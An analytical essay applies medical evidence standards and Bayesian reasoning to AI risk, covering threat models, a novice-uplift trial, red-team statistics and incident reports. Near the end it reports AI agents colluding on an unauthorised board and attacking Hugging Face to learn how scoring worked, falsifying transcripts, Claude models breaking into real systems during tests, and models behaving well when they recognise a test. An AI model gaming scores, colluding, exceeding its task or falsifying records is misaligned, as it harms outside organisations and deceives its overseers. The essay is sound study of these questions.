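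AI researchers have started to make similar distinctions. Uuk and colleagues label evidence by its quality as well as its direction, much as GRADE rates certainty. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists mechanistic evidence as one of seven families of evidence that developers can use to argue that a system is acceptably safe. Reassuring arguments should meet the same standards. A claim that physical barriers will stop a novice, or that engineers would simply switch off a misbehaving system, is also a chain of inferences with untested links.

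The railway forecasts show what can happen when forecasters don't have to say which observations would prove them wrong. A threat model deserves more weight if researchers have named such an observation for each link and somebody has looked for it. By that standard, the biological threat model is better supported than the power-seeking model, because researchers can test most of its stages separately with harmless substitutes. The final step of the power-seeking model has no obvious substitute, and even a realistic simulation would not settle how people and institutions would respond.

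## How should a test result be weighed against a threat model?

Suppose a threat model implies that AI should help novices produce viruses, and a randomised trial then finds no significant difference between novices with AI and novices without it. Someone who follows an evidence hierarchy will side with the trial. But some trials are small, and some threat models have well-tested links, so the right answer depends on how strong each one is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, allows people to do this weighing openly. In terms of odds, it is

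posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are how much more probable one hypothesis is than its rival before the new result. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. If someone starts at 2 to 1 in favour of a hypothesis, and the result is three times as probable under it as under the rival, the odds become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

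Stegenga, in *Evidence of effectiveness* (2022), applies Bayes' rule to the dispute between defenders of trials and defenders of mechanisms. Statistical evidence from a new study enters through the likelihood, while knowledge of mechanisms and earlier statistical studies both influence the prior. Stegenga calls this division a convenience, since the rule also allows a newly discovered mechanism to count as new evidence. Applied to AI, the division puts the test result in the likelihood and the threat model in the prior.

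### Two arguments on each side

Stegenga contrasts "statisticalistas", who think that trials and other studies of groups are enough to judge whether a treatment works, with "mechanistas", who think that evidence of mechanisms is also necessary. He finds two main arguments on each side and works out when each should persuade a Bayesian. He calls a prior extreme if it is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9, and middling if it is around 0.3 to 0.7.

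| Argument | Side | Claim | Persuasive when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based | Statisticalista | If the best studies show an effect, we should believe in it | The statistics are very strong and the prior is not extreme |
| Trouble in the box | Statisticalista | Knowledge of mechanisms is incomplete and misleads us | Mechanisms are too poorly understood to justify an extreme prior |
| Know-how | Mechanista | If we know how a treatment works, we know that it works | Background knowledge justifies an extreme prior |
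| Trouble in the data | Mechanista | Trials are often biased and need outside support | The method is unreliable and the result is not striking |

James Lind's eighteenth-century experiment on scurvy illustrates the evidence-based argument. Lind gave some sailors citrus juice and others vinegar, cider or sea water, and those who had the juice recovered. Nobody could have explained the result, because nobody knew about vitamins, and waiting for an explanation would have meant more deaths. But the argument works only if the prior was not extreme, and we have to ask what is known about mechanisms to find that out. Stegenga concludes that an argument meant for statisticalistas gives some support to their opponents. That is correct, but the support is slight, because checking that nothing in biology rules out an effect is much easier than working out how the effect comes about.

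Stegenga's extreme example of a mistaken mechanism is bloodletting for psychosis. Doctors once believed that an excess of blood and yellow bile caused the illness, so they bled their patients, which was useless at best and very likely harmful. Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ movement*, adds that a gripping account of a mechanism can discourage further investigation. In Bayesian terms, an account like this should have left the prior somewhere in the middle. Stegenga thinks this is the usual situation in medicine, because hardly any mechanism meets Howick's standard of being "not incomplete", taken literally.

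The know-how argument is strongest for parachutes, which nobody needs a trial to believe in, and for prayers said years after patients had left hospital, which no ordinary trial could make credible. It also works for vague predictions. Drugs called PPAR modulators change the activity of many genes throughout the body, so we can be confident that a new one will have many side effects, even if we don't know which. Similarly, threat models can strongly support the claim that AI will help some attackers with some steps, without showing whether it will double anyone's chance of success. Stegenga also points out that scientists seldom test a hypothesis whose prior probability is extreme, so the argument rarely applies to questions worth a trial.

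He analyses trouble in the data through P(*E*), the overall probability of getting the result *E*. If several biases could each have produced *E*, then

P(*E*) = P(*E* | effect) P(effect) + P(*E* | bias 1) P(bias 1) + P(*E* | bias 2) P(bias 2) + …

A complete calculation would also include luck. The more easily a bias could have produced the result, the less the result supports a real effect. Suppose a sound trial has a 90% chance of a positive result if a drug works and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 36. If there is a one in five chance that the trial has a flaw that would make it positive whether or not the drug works, the two probabilities become 92% and 22%, and the ratio falls to about 4.

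The weight of a test result depends on how much more improbable it is under one hypothesis than under another. A very high or very low P(*E* | *H*) can't settle the matter alone, because the exact result of almost any trial is improbable under every hypothesis. Stegenga sometimes writes as if it could, but he recognises the need for a comparison when he discusses bias.

### What the laboratory counts support

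In the Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Take two hypotheses, that AI makes no difference and that it doubles the chance of success. If *a* is the chance of success with AI and *c* the chance without it, the probability of exactly these counts is

C(77, 4) *a*⁴ (1 − *a*)⁷³ × C(76, 5) *c*⁵ (1 − *c*)⁷¹,

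where C(77, 4) is the number of ways to pick 4 people out of 77. Neither hypothesis specifies the success rate itself, so a simple method is to give each one the rate that makes the counts most probable. If AI makes no difference, *a* and *c* are equal, and the best value is 9/153, or 5.9%. If AI doubles success, *a* = 2*c*. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero then gives 306*c*² − 244*c* + 9 = 0, so *c* is 3.9% and *a* is 7.8%. The table adds a fivefold effect, worked out in the same way.

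| Hypothesis | Rates without and with AI | Chance of 5 in 76 | Chance of 4 in 77 | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 5.9%, 5.9% | 0.176 | 0.194 | 0.0341 |
| Doubling | 3.9%, 7.8% | 0.098 | 0.135 | 0.0132 |
| Fivefold | 1.9%, 9.5% | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.0009 |

Dividing 0.0341 by 0.0132 gives 2.58, so the counts are only about 2.6 times as likely under no effect as under a doubling. Assuming that one of these two hypotheses is true, someone who began with even odds should give a doubling a probability of 28%. Someone whose threat model justified odds of 4 to 1 for a doubling should still think it more likely than not, at 61%, and someone who began at 1 to 4 should lower that probability to 9%.

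Hong and colleagues accurately report "no significant difference" in the main outcome, but readers could easily mistake that for a finding that AI doesn't help. A non-significant result means only that the data are reasonably compatible with no effect. They may be almost as compatible with an effect that would matter a great deal. These counts barely distinguish no effect from AI halving the success rate, since the likelihood ratio between the two is 1.2 to 1. Most people would dismiss the second possibility because of their prior beliefs about how AI helps.

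The same counts are strong evidence against a fivefold effect, at about 39 to 1. The organisers say in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which fits these figures well.

The ratio of 2.6 depends on the method. A full Bayesian analysis would average over the possible success rates instead of picking the best one for each hypothesis. If every unaided rate up to 50% was equally likely beforehand, the ratio rises to about 4. If other research had already established that exactly 6.6% of such novices succeed without AI, it would be about 13. Much of the trial's weakness therefore comes from uncertainty about how often novices succeed without AI. METR's commentary lists a better estimate of this baseline as one of the trial's main benefits, and later trials can use it. The main outcome also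 leaves out most of the data. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and found a 78% probability that AI raised success on the core sequence at least a little.

### When should a trial override the prior?

The CAST trial of heart drugs is an example of strong evidence. In it, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. By the same method, those deaths favour the hypothesis that the drugs doubled mortality over the hypothesis of no effect by about 2,400 to 1. A cardiologist who had thought no effect fifty times as likely as a doubling should have ended up 98% sure of the doubling. The case for the drugs relied on a poorly understood mechanism and an untested assumption that fewer extra heartbeats would mean fewer deaths. It therefore never justified an extreme prior, and the trial result rightly outweighed it.

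A trial's size matters this much because likelihood ratios multiply. If the Active Site trial had been ten times as large with the same success rates (40 of 770 and 50 of 760), its ratio would have been 2.58 to the tenth power, or about 13,000 to 1. The three people with different priors would then all have put the probability of a doubling below 0.1%, so their disagreement about the threat model would no longer have mattered.

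In very large trials, flaws limit the strength of the evidence more than chance does. If there is even a 1% chance that a defect would have produced the same result whichever hypothesis was true, the likelihood ratio can't go much above 100, however many people take part. The METR commentary suggests ways in which the Active Site trial might have missed real help from AI. For instance, two fifths of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, and outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. If a trial of this kind would probably miss real help to determined attackers, a null result was likely whether or not AI could help them, so it is only weak evidence that AI can't.

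Capability tests without a control group have a similar problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". Suppose a test exposes a dangerous ability 60% of the time when a model has it, and never raises a false alarm. A model with the ability will pass 40% of the time and a model without it will always pass, so a pass is only 2.5 times as likely if the model lacks the ability. A well-supported threat model can therefore remain credible after one pass.

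### Priors for events without precedent

One objection is that nobody knows what prior to start from when the event has never happened. Before the Active Site results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters and experts how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

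Stegenga replies that facts and theory constrain priors, and that his analysis only needs to class them as extreme or middling. This answer works well for most drugs but poorly for catastrophes, because every probability in that range counts as extreme on his definition, yet a 1% risk could justify precautions that would be absurd at 0.005%. Williamson (2022), in *Bayesianism from a philosophical perspective and its application to medicine*, notes that Bayesian philosophers routinely require people to match their beliefs to known probabilities where these are available. That requirement would determine a prior about how often novices succeed in a laboratory, but no probability is known for a pandemic started with the help of AI.

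The best response is to apply Bayes' rule to the individual links of a threat model. For example, earlier trials and transcripts can keep reasonable prior odds that AI doubles novices' success between, say, 1 to 4 and 4 to 1. Analysts can then report the updated probability for each prior in that range. If the probabilities are as far apart as 9% and 61%, readers will know that the evidence hasn't settled the question.

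Of the 65 forecasters who replied to a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk after learning the trial's results, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, about what a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1 would produce. A small change makes sense, because the trial was weak evidence and bears on only some of the ways an outbreak could start. The forecasts also moved closer together, but the respondents had seen one another's answers by then, so the trial may not explain much of that convergence.

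A single number also doesn't show how good a threat model is. Two people can give a claim a probability of 50%, one because she knows nothing about it and the other because he has tested most of the links and found evidence on both sides. The next result should usually change her estimate more than his. Philosophers call a probability resilient if new evidence tends not to shift it, and *Medical Mechanisms and the Resilience of Probabilities* (2019) argues that assessing evidence of mechanisms by explicit criteria makes probabilities more resilient. A threat model that has survived several attempts to refute it should therefore be harder to overturn than an untested one, even if both lead to the same prior.

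### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying a prior by a test result's likelihood ratio is valid only if the prior doesn't already reflect that result, but priors about AI risk often do. For example, an expert who became worried after reading that models outscore virologists would be counting the same evidence twice if they then treated those scores as new confirmation of their worries.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that people often design capability tests around a threat model. If both the test and the threat model assume that attackers mainly lack written knowledge, a high score on a knowledge test will look like independent support for the threat model, even though the score has no bearing on whether that assumption is true.

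Counting the same evidence twice can cause a large error. Suppose the prior odds of danger are 1 to 4, and a threat model and a test each seem to favour danger by 5 to 1. Treating them as independent raises the probability of danger to 86%. If the test adds nothing to the evidence already in the threat model, the correct figure is 56%.

The Bayesian remedy is to calculate each new likelihood ratio on the assumption that all the earlier evidence is already known. For evidence *E*₂ that arrives after *E*₁, the ratio is

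P(*E*₂ | *H*, *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | not-*H*, *E*₁).

A Bayesian network helps people keep track of which quantities depend on which by showing the dependencies as arrows in a diagram. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses the benchmark score as a starting point for later estimates in its network. The network also assumes a form of independence between the stages of an attack. The paper acknowledges this assumption and says later versions can relax it. But a network shows only the connections somebody thought to draw, so if the modellers and the test designers share a mistaken picture of how attackers work, the network will contain the same mistake.

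An easier safeguard is to write down the prior before the test. The forecasters did this for the Active Site trial, so anyone can check how much the results changed their estimates. Recording the prior doesn't remove shared assumptions, but it prevents people from quietly adjusting the threat model to fit the result and then citing the result as confirmation.

### Do fixed rankings restrain bias?

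Some defenders of strict evidence hierarchies concede that evidence about mechanisms is informative but argue that regulators should still mostly leave it out. Andreoletti and Teira, in *Rules versus Standards* (2019), distinguish a rule, such as "no dogs in the bar", from a standard, such as "only good dogs in the bar". A rule excludes some cases it shouldn't, such as guide dogs, but it leaves little to argue about. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has mostly followed a rule of approving a drug if two randomised trials are positive. Weighing all the evidence case by case is a standard, and it gives interested parties more opportunity to influence the decision.

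Andreoletti and Teira cite a study of 379 meetings of the agency's advisory committees, which found that members with financial ties to drug companies tended to vote for the sponsor, especially when the evidence was ambiguous. They also note that the agency later withdrew fewer than 2% of the drugs it approved between 1950 and 2011, and they challenge critics to show that a more flexible system would do better at a similar cost. They admit that the figure is a rough guide. It omits useless drugs that stayed on sale and good drugs that never reached the market.

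Sung and Holman's *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation* (2023) examines a case in which the FDA did let evidence of a mechanism supplement trials. Aducanumab clears amyloid plaques, deposits in the brain that many researchers think contribute to Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two identical trials with nearly 3,300 patients because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. Further analysis found a benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. Biogen attributed the failure to a few patients who declined quickly, and pointed to a smaller study in which the drug had removed plaques. All of the FDA's advisers recommended rejection except one, who abstained, but the agency approved the drug in June 2021 on condition that Biogen run another trial. Sung and Holman wanted philosophers to take a position on the case before the outcome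 was known. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024, before the new trial could show whether it worked.

The case is a fair warning about motivated reasoning, but Bayes' rule does not permit what Biogen did. Someone who had fixed a prior in advance would have had to update on both trials, including the failed one, and could not have decided afterwards which patients to leave out. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding FDA draft, now recommends that companies specify and justify their priors before a trial, show that they did not pick only favourable studies, and check how far the conclusions depend on the prior. It also discusses sceptical priors, which start from doubt that a drug has a large effect. Most of its examples build priors from earlier trials, however, so it is only indirect evidence that anyone could discipline a prior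 based on a threat model.

Motivated priors are most dangerous when tests are weak. With a ratio of 2.6 to 1, a developer and a critic can report 9% and 61% from the same counts. With 13,000 to 1, neither could change the result much by choosing a convenient prior. Sceptical priors would also have to be reversed for AI. A drug company wants to find an effect, so the sceptic starts by doubting that there is one. An AI developer would usually prefer to find that its model gives attackers no help, so the sceptic should start by assuming that it does help and require the developer to produce evidence against this.

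A fixed rule can't avoid the problem if it has the wrong trigger. If a rule allowed the release of any model unless a randomised trial found significant uplift, nobody could choose a convenient prior, but the developer could still choose a trial too small to detect a real effect.

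## What can tests and incidents show about rare or catastrophic harm?

Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in trials, and the drug kills one patient in 5,000. The trials may show clearly that the drug works, but there is a 55% chance that none of the participants will die from it. Doctors find out about such harms later, from ordinary use. AI developers have the same difficulty, since a test long enough to show what a model usually does can be far too short to show what it does once in 100,000 times.

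### Should the ranking be different for harms?

Doctors discovered the harm caused by thalidomide from individual cases. From the late 1950s, doctors in many countries prescribed the drug as a sedative and for morning sickness. In 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia reported that women who had taken it early in pregnancy were having babies with severely malformed limbs, and its makers withdrew it. Case reports rank near the bottom of an evidence hierarchy, but these were convincing because such malformations were otherwise extremely rare.

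The Oxford hierarchies make little allowance for this. CEBM's *Levels of Evidence* (2009) had a single column for treatment and harm. The 2011 table by Howick and colleagues has separate rows for common and rare harms, but both rows start with systematic reviews of randomised trials and end with mechanism-based reasoning. For common harms, the top level also includes reviews of some case-control studies and observational studies with a dramatic effect. For rare harms, it includes only reviews of randomised trials and n-of-1 trials. This seems backwards, because trials are weakest at detecting rare harms. Pooling many trials helps, but an n-of-1 trial, which studies a single patient, is unlikely to reveal a reaction that affects one person in several thousand.

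The epidemiologist Vandenbroucke (2008) proposed two hierarchies of evidence in *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science*. He keeps the usual order for testing whether a treatment works and reverses it for discovery and explanation, so that case reports and odd findings come first and randomised trials last. His main argument is that testing a benefit takes randomisation because doctors may choose whom to treat by how ill each patient is, which causes confounding, but they can't choose by the risk of a side effect that nobody expects. For example, a doctor can't predict whether a patient who has never had any kind of penicillin will get a rash from ampicillin, so records of routine care can show how often such rashes occur about as well as a trial could.

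Vandenbroucke distrusts some observational research, such as comparisons of death rates between vegetarians and other people. The two groups also differ in education, background and concern for their health, so he thinks these comparisons reveal little about diet. He accepts that most ideas suggested by an odd observation are wrong, and recommends checking them with studies of a different design, because repeating the same design can repeat the same bias. He suggests that trials look more reliable partly because researchers start them only when a treatment has about an even chance of being worthwhile. If researchers ran 100,000 trials of ideas that each had a one in 100,000 chance of being true, about 5,000 trials would be positive by chance, and only about one of the ideas would be true.

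Osimani (2013), in *Hunting Side Effects and Explaining Them*, concludes that reversing the hierarchy for side effects may not be the real solution. She objects that any ranking encourages people to rely on the best study and discard the rest. If one study finds a harm by following patients who chose their own treatment, and a later trial finds no significant difference, someone who uses the hierarchy will drop the earlier study. Osimani would use all the evidence, including case reports and mechanisms, to judge how probable the harm is.

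She argues that this suits harms especially well. Almost every new drug turns out to have side effects that its trials missed, so a report of one should not be surprising. Evidence of harm also builds up slowly, and it is a mistake to act in the meantime as if nothing were known. Her best argument is that demanding a trial protects patients when a company claims that its drug works, but protects the company when patients report that the drug harmed them.

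The argument from experience is weaker. Knowing that a drug probably has some undiscovered side effect gives little reason to believe in any particular one. Osimani blames the thalidomide disaster partly on this kind of ignorance, because many drugs are mixtures of two mirror-image molecules and companies usually study the effects of only one. But the two forms of thalidomide turn into each other in the body, so selling only one would not have prevented the harm.

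Osimani's main example is the suspicion that paracetamol causes asthma. In a survey of 73,000 nurses, women who took it on more than 14 days a month were 1.63 times as likely to develop asthma as those who did not take it. In a trial of 1,879 asthmatic children, those who took paracetamol for a respiratory infection needed more outpatient visits for asthma than those who took ibuprofen. Laboratory work suggests several mechanisms, including that paracetamol uses up a substance that protects the airways from damage. Sales of the drug also rose at about the same time as asthma did.

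This evidence gives reasonable grounds for concern, but Vandenbroucke's argument for trusting observational studies doesn't apply to it. People take paracetamol for fevers, often during chest infections that may themselves contribute to asthma. Some parents may also choose it because they have heard that ibuprofen is risky for asthmatic children. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether paracetamol made asthma worse or ibuprofen made it better. Several researchers therefore still wanted a placebo-controlled trial when Osimani wrote, for reasons that went beyond attachment to the hierarchy.

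The best kind of evidence about a harm depends mostly on how often the harm happens without the suspected cause. Case reports don't help when the harm is already common. People who have had a heart attack often die of cardiac arrest anyway, so no doctor could have told from a single death that the heart drugs in the CAST trial were to blame. Similarly, if AI makes ordinary fraud slightly more common, nobody will be able to tell from a single fraud, and researchers will need a comparison. But if an AI agent breaks into a company's network when nobody asked it to, one well-documented case is enough to show that this can happen.

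### How the cancer agency uses mechanisms

The International Agency for Research on Cancer's *Preamble* (2019) sets out rules for combining human, animal and mechanistic studies. If the human studies are sufficient to establish a causal link, the agency puts the substance in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", whatever the other evidence shows.

IARC can also place a substance in Group 1 when studies of cancer in humans are weak or missing. It then requires sufficient evidence that the substance causes cancer in animals, and strong evidence from exposed people that it has "key characteristics" of carcinogens. The ten characteristics include damaging DNA, causing chronic inflammation and suppressing the immune system.

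PFOA, a chemical used for decades to make non-stick coatings, is an example. In IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025), experts rated the human evidence as limited because some studies linked PFOA to cancers of the kidney and testis and others did not. They rated the animal evidence as sufficient because PFOA had caused tumours in both male and female rats in one well-conducted study. People exposed to PFOA also had altered gene regulation and responded less well to vaccines, a sign of immune suppression. The experts put PFOA in Group 1 because of the animal evidence together with this evidence of mechanism. Without the findings in exposed people, the cancer studies in people and animals would have supported only Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic".

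The evidence of mechanism for PFOS, a related chemical, was also strong. But the evidence from animals was limited and the evidence from humans was inadequate, so IARC put PFOS in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic". Evidence of mechanism can therefore raise a classification much further when other evidence supports it than it can by itself.

*Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments* (2024), a commentary, argues that IARC overstated the evidence for both chemicals, because the human studies are weak and inconsistent and the animal studies have statistical problems. The criticism of the human studies does little to weaken the case for PFOA's classification, since IARC also rated those studies as limited and did not rely on them, but the criticism of the animal studies matters more, because the "sufficient" rating for animal evidence depended on a single experiment in rats.

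If AI risk were assessed by IARC's rules, evidence of mechanism could support a claim about a catastrophe that has never happened, but a threat model would have to be more than plausible. IARC distinguishes key characteristics, which researchers have observed, from hypothesised pathways, which are proposed sequences of events. Most threat models resemble hypothesised pathways. To meet IARC's standard, researchers would have to observe the dangerous behaviour in real conditions and also produce the harm in a realistic substitute, as they produced tumours in rats. They can do this for an attack on a computer network, but not for a whole society losing control of its AI systems.

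IARC puts a substance in Group 3, "not classifiable", if the evidence is too weak for any other group, and says that this is not a finding of safety. It accepts evidence as suggesting that a substance does not cause cancer in humans only if there are several high-quality studies that cover the full range of exposure, with consistent results and narrow confidence intervals. Follow-up much shorter than about 30 years cannot provide such evidence, because cancers can take decades to appear. Even when studies meet these conditions, IARC says that a very small risk "can never be excluded".

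### What a clean record rules out

The size of the risk that remains after a clean record is easy to calculate. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to each test prompt with probability *p*, and that the answers are independent, so that one harmful answer makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability of no harmful answers to *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

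(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026) applies it to red-teaming in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The widely used AdvBench set has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 0.6%, or one in 174. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce more than 5,000 harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest set Kaur examined, the bound falls to about one in 700.

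The bound does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is lower, which would depend on what we believed beforehand. Kaur therefore also calculates likelihood ratios. Take two hypotheses, that the model gives harmful answers once in 1,000 prompts, and that it does so half as often. A clean record on 520 prompts has a probability of 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is

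(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77.

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. The table shows the same calculation for other rates, each compared with half that rate, and the number of clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold.

| Higher rate | Chance of a clean record on 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio | Clean prompts for a tenfold shift |
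|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

Two similar rates are always hard to tell apart, but replacing the halved rate with zero makes little difference here. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers is only 1.7 times as likely from a model that never gives them as from one that gives them at a rate of one in 1,000.

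Clean records are much more informative about common failures than about rare ones. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the record favours a failure rate of one in 200 over one in 100 by about 14 to 1. Even a record with one harmful answer would favour the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because a model with the higher rate would probably have given about five. When the rates compared are one in 2,000 and one in 1,000, a single harmful answer favours the higher rate, but only by 1.54 to 1.

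Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result could shift the odds, given a limit on the size of the test. For a fixed set of prompts, a record with no failures is the strongest possible evidence of safety, and rescoring the same answers can't strengthen it. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, then for failures rarer than about one in 70,000, even a record with no failures would not halve the odds of the higher of the two failure rates being compared. Kaur does not say that any particular catastrophic failure is that rare, since nobody has measured the rates. But if one is, a larger set of prompts won't be enough, and developers will need a different kind of evidence.

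### Why a better test beats a longer one

One alternative is a test on which safe and unsafe models perform very differently. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a test gets a harmful answer from an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the probability that it gets one from an acceptable model. After *n* independent attempts with no harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose a skilled team can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, figures that Kaur chose for illustration. If the team tries once and fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, which favours the acceptable model by 9 to 1. About 4,400 clean prompts would provide equally strong evidence that a model's rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000.

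If the team can break 90% of both kinds of model, its failure to break a model is no evidence of which kind that model is. The attack success rate that red-teaming reports often emphasise is therefore a poor guide to a test's value unless researchers also know how often the test succeeds against acceptable models. To estimate *q*₁, researchers can run the test on a model they know has the dangerous ability or flaw, which Kaur calls a positive control. Developers often have such models but rarely publish the results. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because researchers must first know that a model is acceptable.

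All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which is often false. Test designers tend to write many prompts from the same template, so a model that handles one correctly will probably handle the others too. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of about 2% instead of 0.6%.

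If a person sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one based on the last answer, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start again without knowing what the first person learned. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would undermine independence even more, because every harmless answer would have the same cause.

Counting failures by prompt can also hide how often a model gives harmful answers. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model had failed on four of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts on which it fails. But the company had sampled five answers to each prompt, and what it published doesn't show how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The rate per answer is the one that matters to users, because they receive individual answers.

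### Incidents as case reports

A single confirmed incident can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but a clean record cannot rule out that capability when the behaviour is rare. If a procedure falsely reports a dangerous ability 5% of the time, and a model with the ability can reproduce the result, that result favours the model having the ability by about 20 to 1. Kaur warns against comparing this figure directly with the 0.77 for clean prompts, because the first concerns whether a model can do something and the second concerns how often it does it.

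In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

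Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

These reports show that AI agents sometimes go beyond their assigned task and attack real organisations. Before these incidents, that step in a threat model depended on experiments and inference. The reports also support each other, because the incidents involved different developers, models and circumstances. By Vandenbroucke's standard, this is better replication than hundreds more agents behaving the same way in a single run. But all the incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, so they provide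 much less evidence about agents doing ordinary office work.

They also don't show how often agents behave like this. Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58%, but those 1,200 had already found the message board and were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched. Dividing by the total would give a few per cent at most, but that wouldn't be a reliable rate either, because the agents shared information and gave each other assignments. Similarly, 700 cases of food poisoning at one banquet are evidence about only one kitchen. For predicting how often such attacks will happen, the Hugging Face incident is closer to one event than to 700.

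A count of published incidents is also an unreliable numerator, because someone has to notice each incident, investigate it and decide to disclose it. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its decisions about the report, although it stands by the conclusions. It also had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Doctors writing case reports must allow for patients' faulty memories, but rarely for patients altering their medical records.

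Further experiments could make the reports more informative. When doctors suspect that a drug caused a reaction, they sometimes stop the drug to see whether the reaction goes away and, if it is safe, give it again to see whether the reaction returns. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants similar checks, in which independent researchers could run the models, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search training records to find out how often it happened before. Researchers could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. Searching the records would help most with estimating frequency, because it would show the total number of runs in which the behaviour could have appeared.

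Even a reliable frequency would not show how bad the worst case is, because an incident shows only that harm at least that serious is possible. The attack on Hugging Face was far from a catastrophe, and its outcome depended on the agents' goals, which systems they could reach and how soon somebody stopped them. Investigators need a threat model to estimate what agents with other goals or more access would have done, but they can now base some of its steps on the record of a real attack.

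## Do test results carry over to new models, other users and real conditions?

Every test and every incident involves particular systems, people and circumstances. Extrapolation means applying what was learned from them to cases nobody has studied, and doctors do this whenever they prescribe. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, note that trials sometimes exclude up to 90% of potential participants. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but it killed a significant number of elderly patients once doctors prescribed it routinely. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people's livers do this less well.

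A trial's average result may not apply even to everyone who took part. In a large European trial, surgery to clear a narrowed artery in the neck seemed to raise mortality by about 0.5%. But a researcher who looked only at the patients with severe narrowing found that the operation helped them.

### From "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us"

*A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (Cartwright, 2011) argues that even an ideal trial shows only that a treatment caused the outcome in some members of the study. Cartwright calls this an "it works somewhere" claim, whereas doctors and governments need to know that "it will work for us". For a treatment to work in a new setting, it must have a stable tendency to promote the outcome, the setting must contain the supporting factors it depends on, and nothing in the setting can overwhelm its effect. For example, a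 magnet attracts metal almost anywhere, but it won't lift wood or a piece of iron that is too heavy.

The usual advice is to apply a result wherever the patients resemble those in the trial. Cartwright objects that researchers run trials because they don't know all the factors that matter, so they are badly placed to judge who counts as similar.

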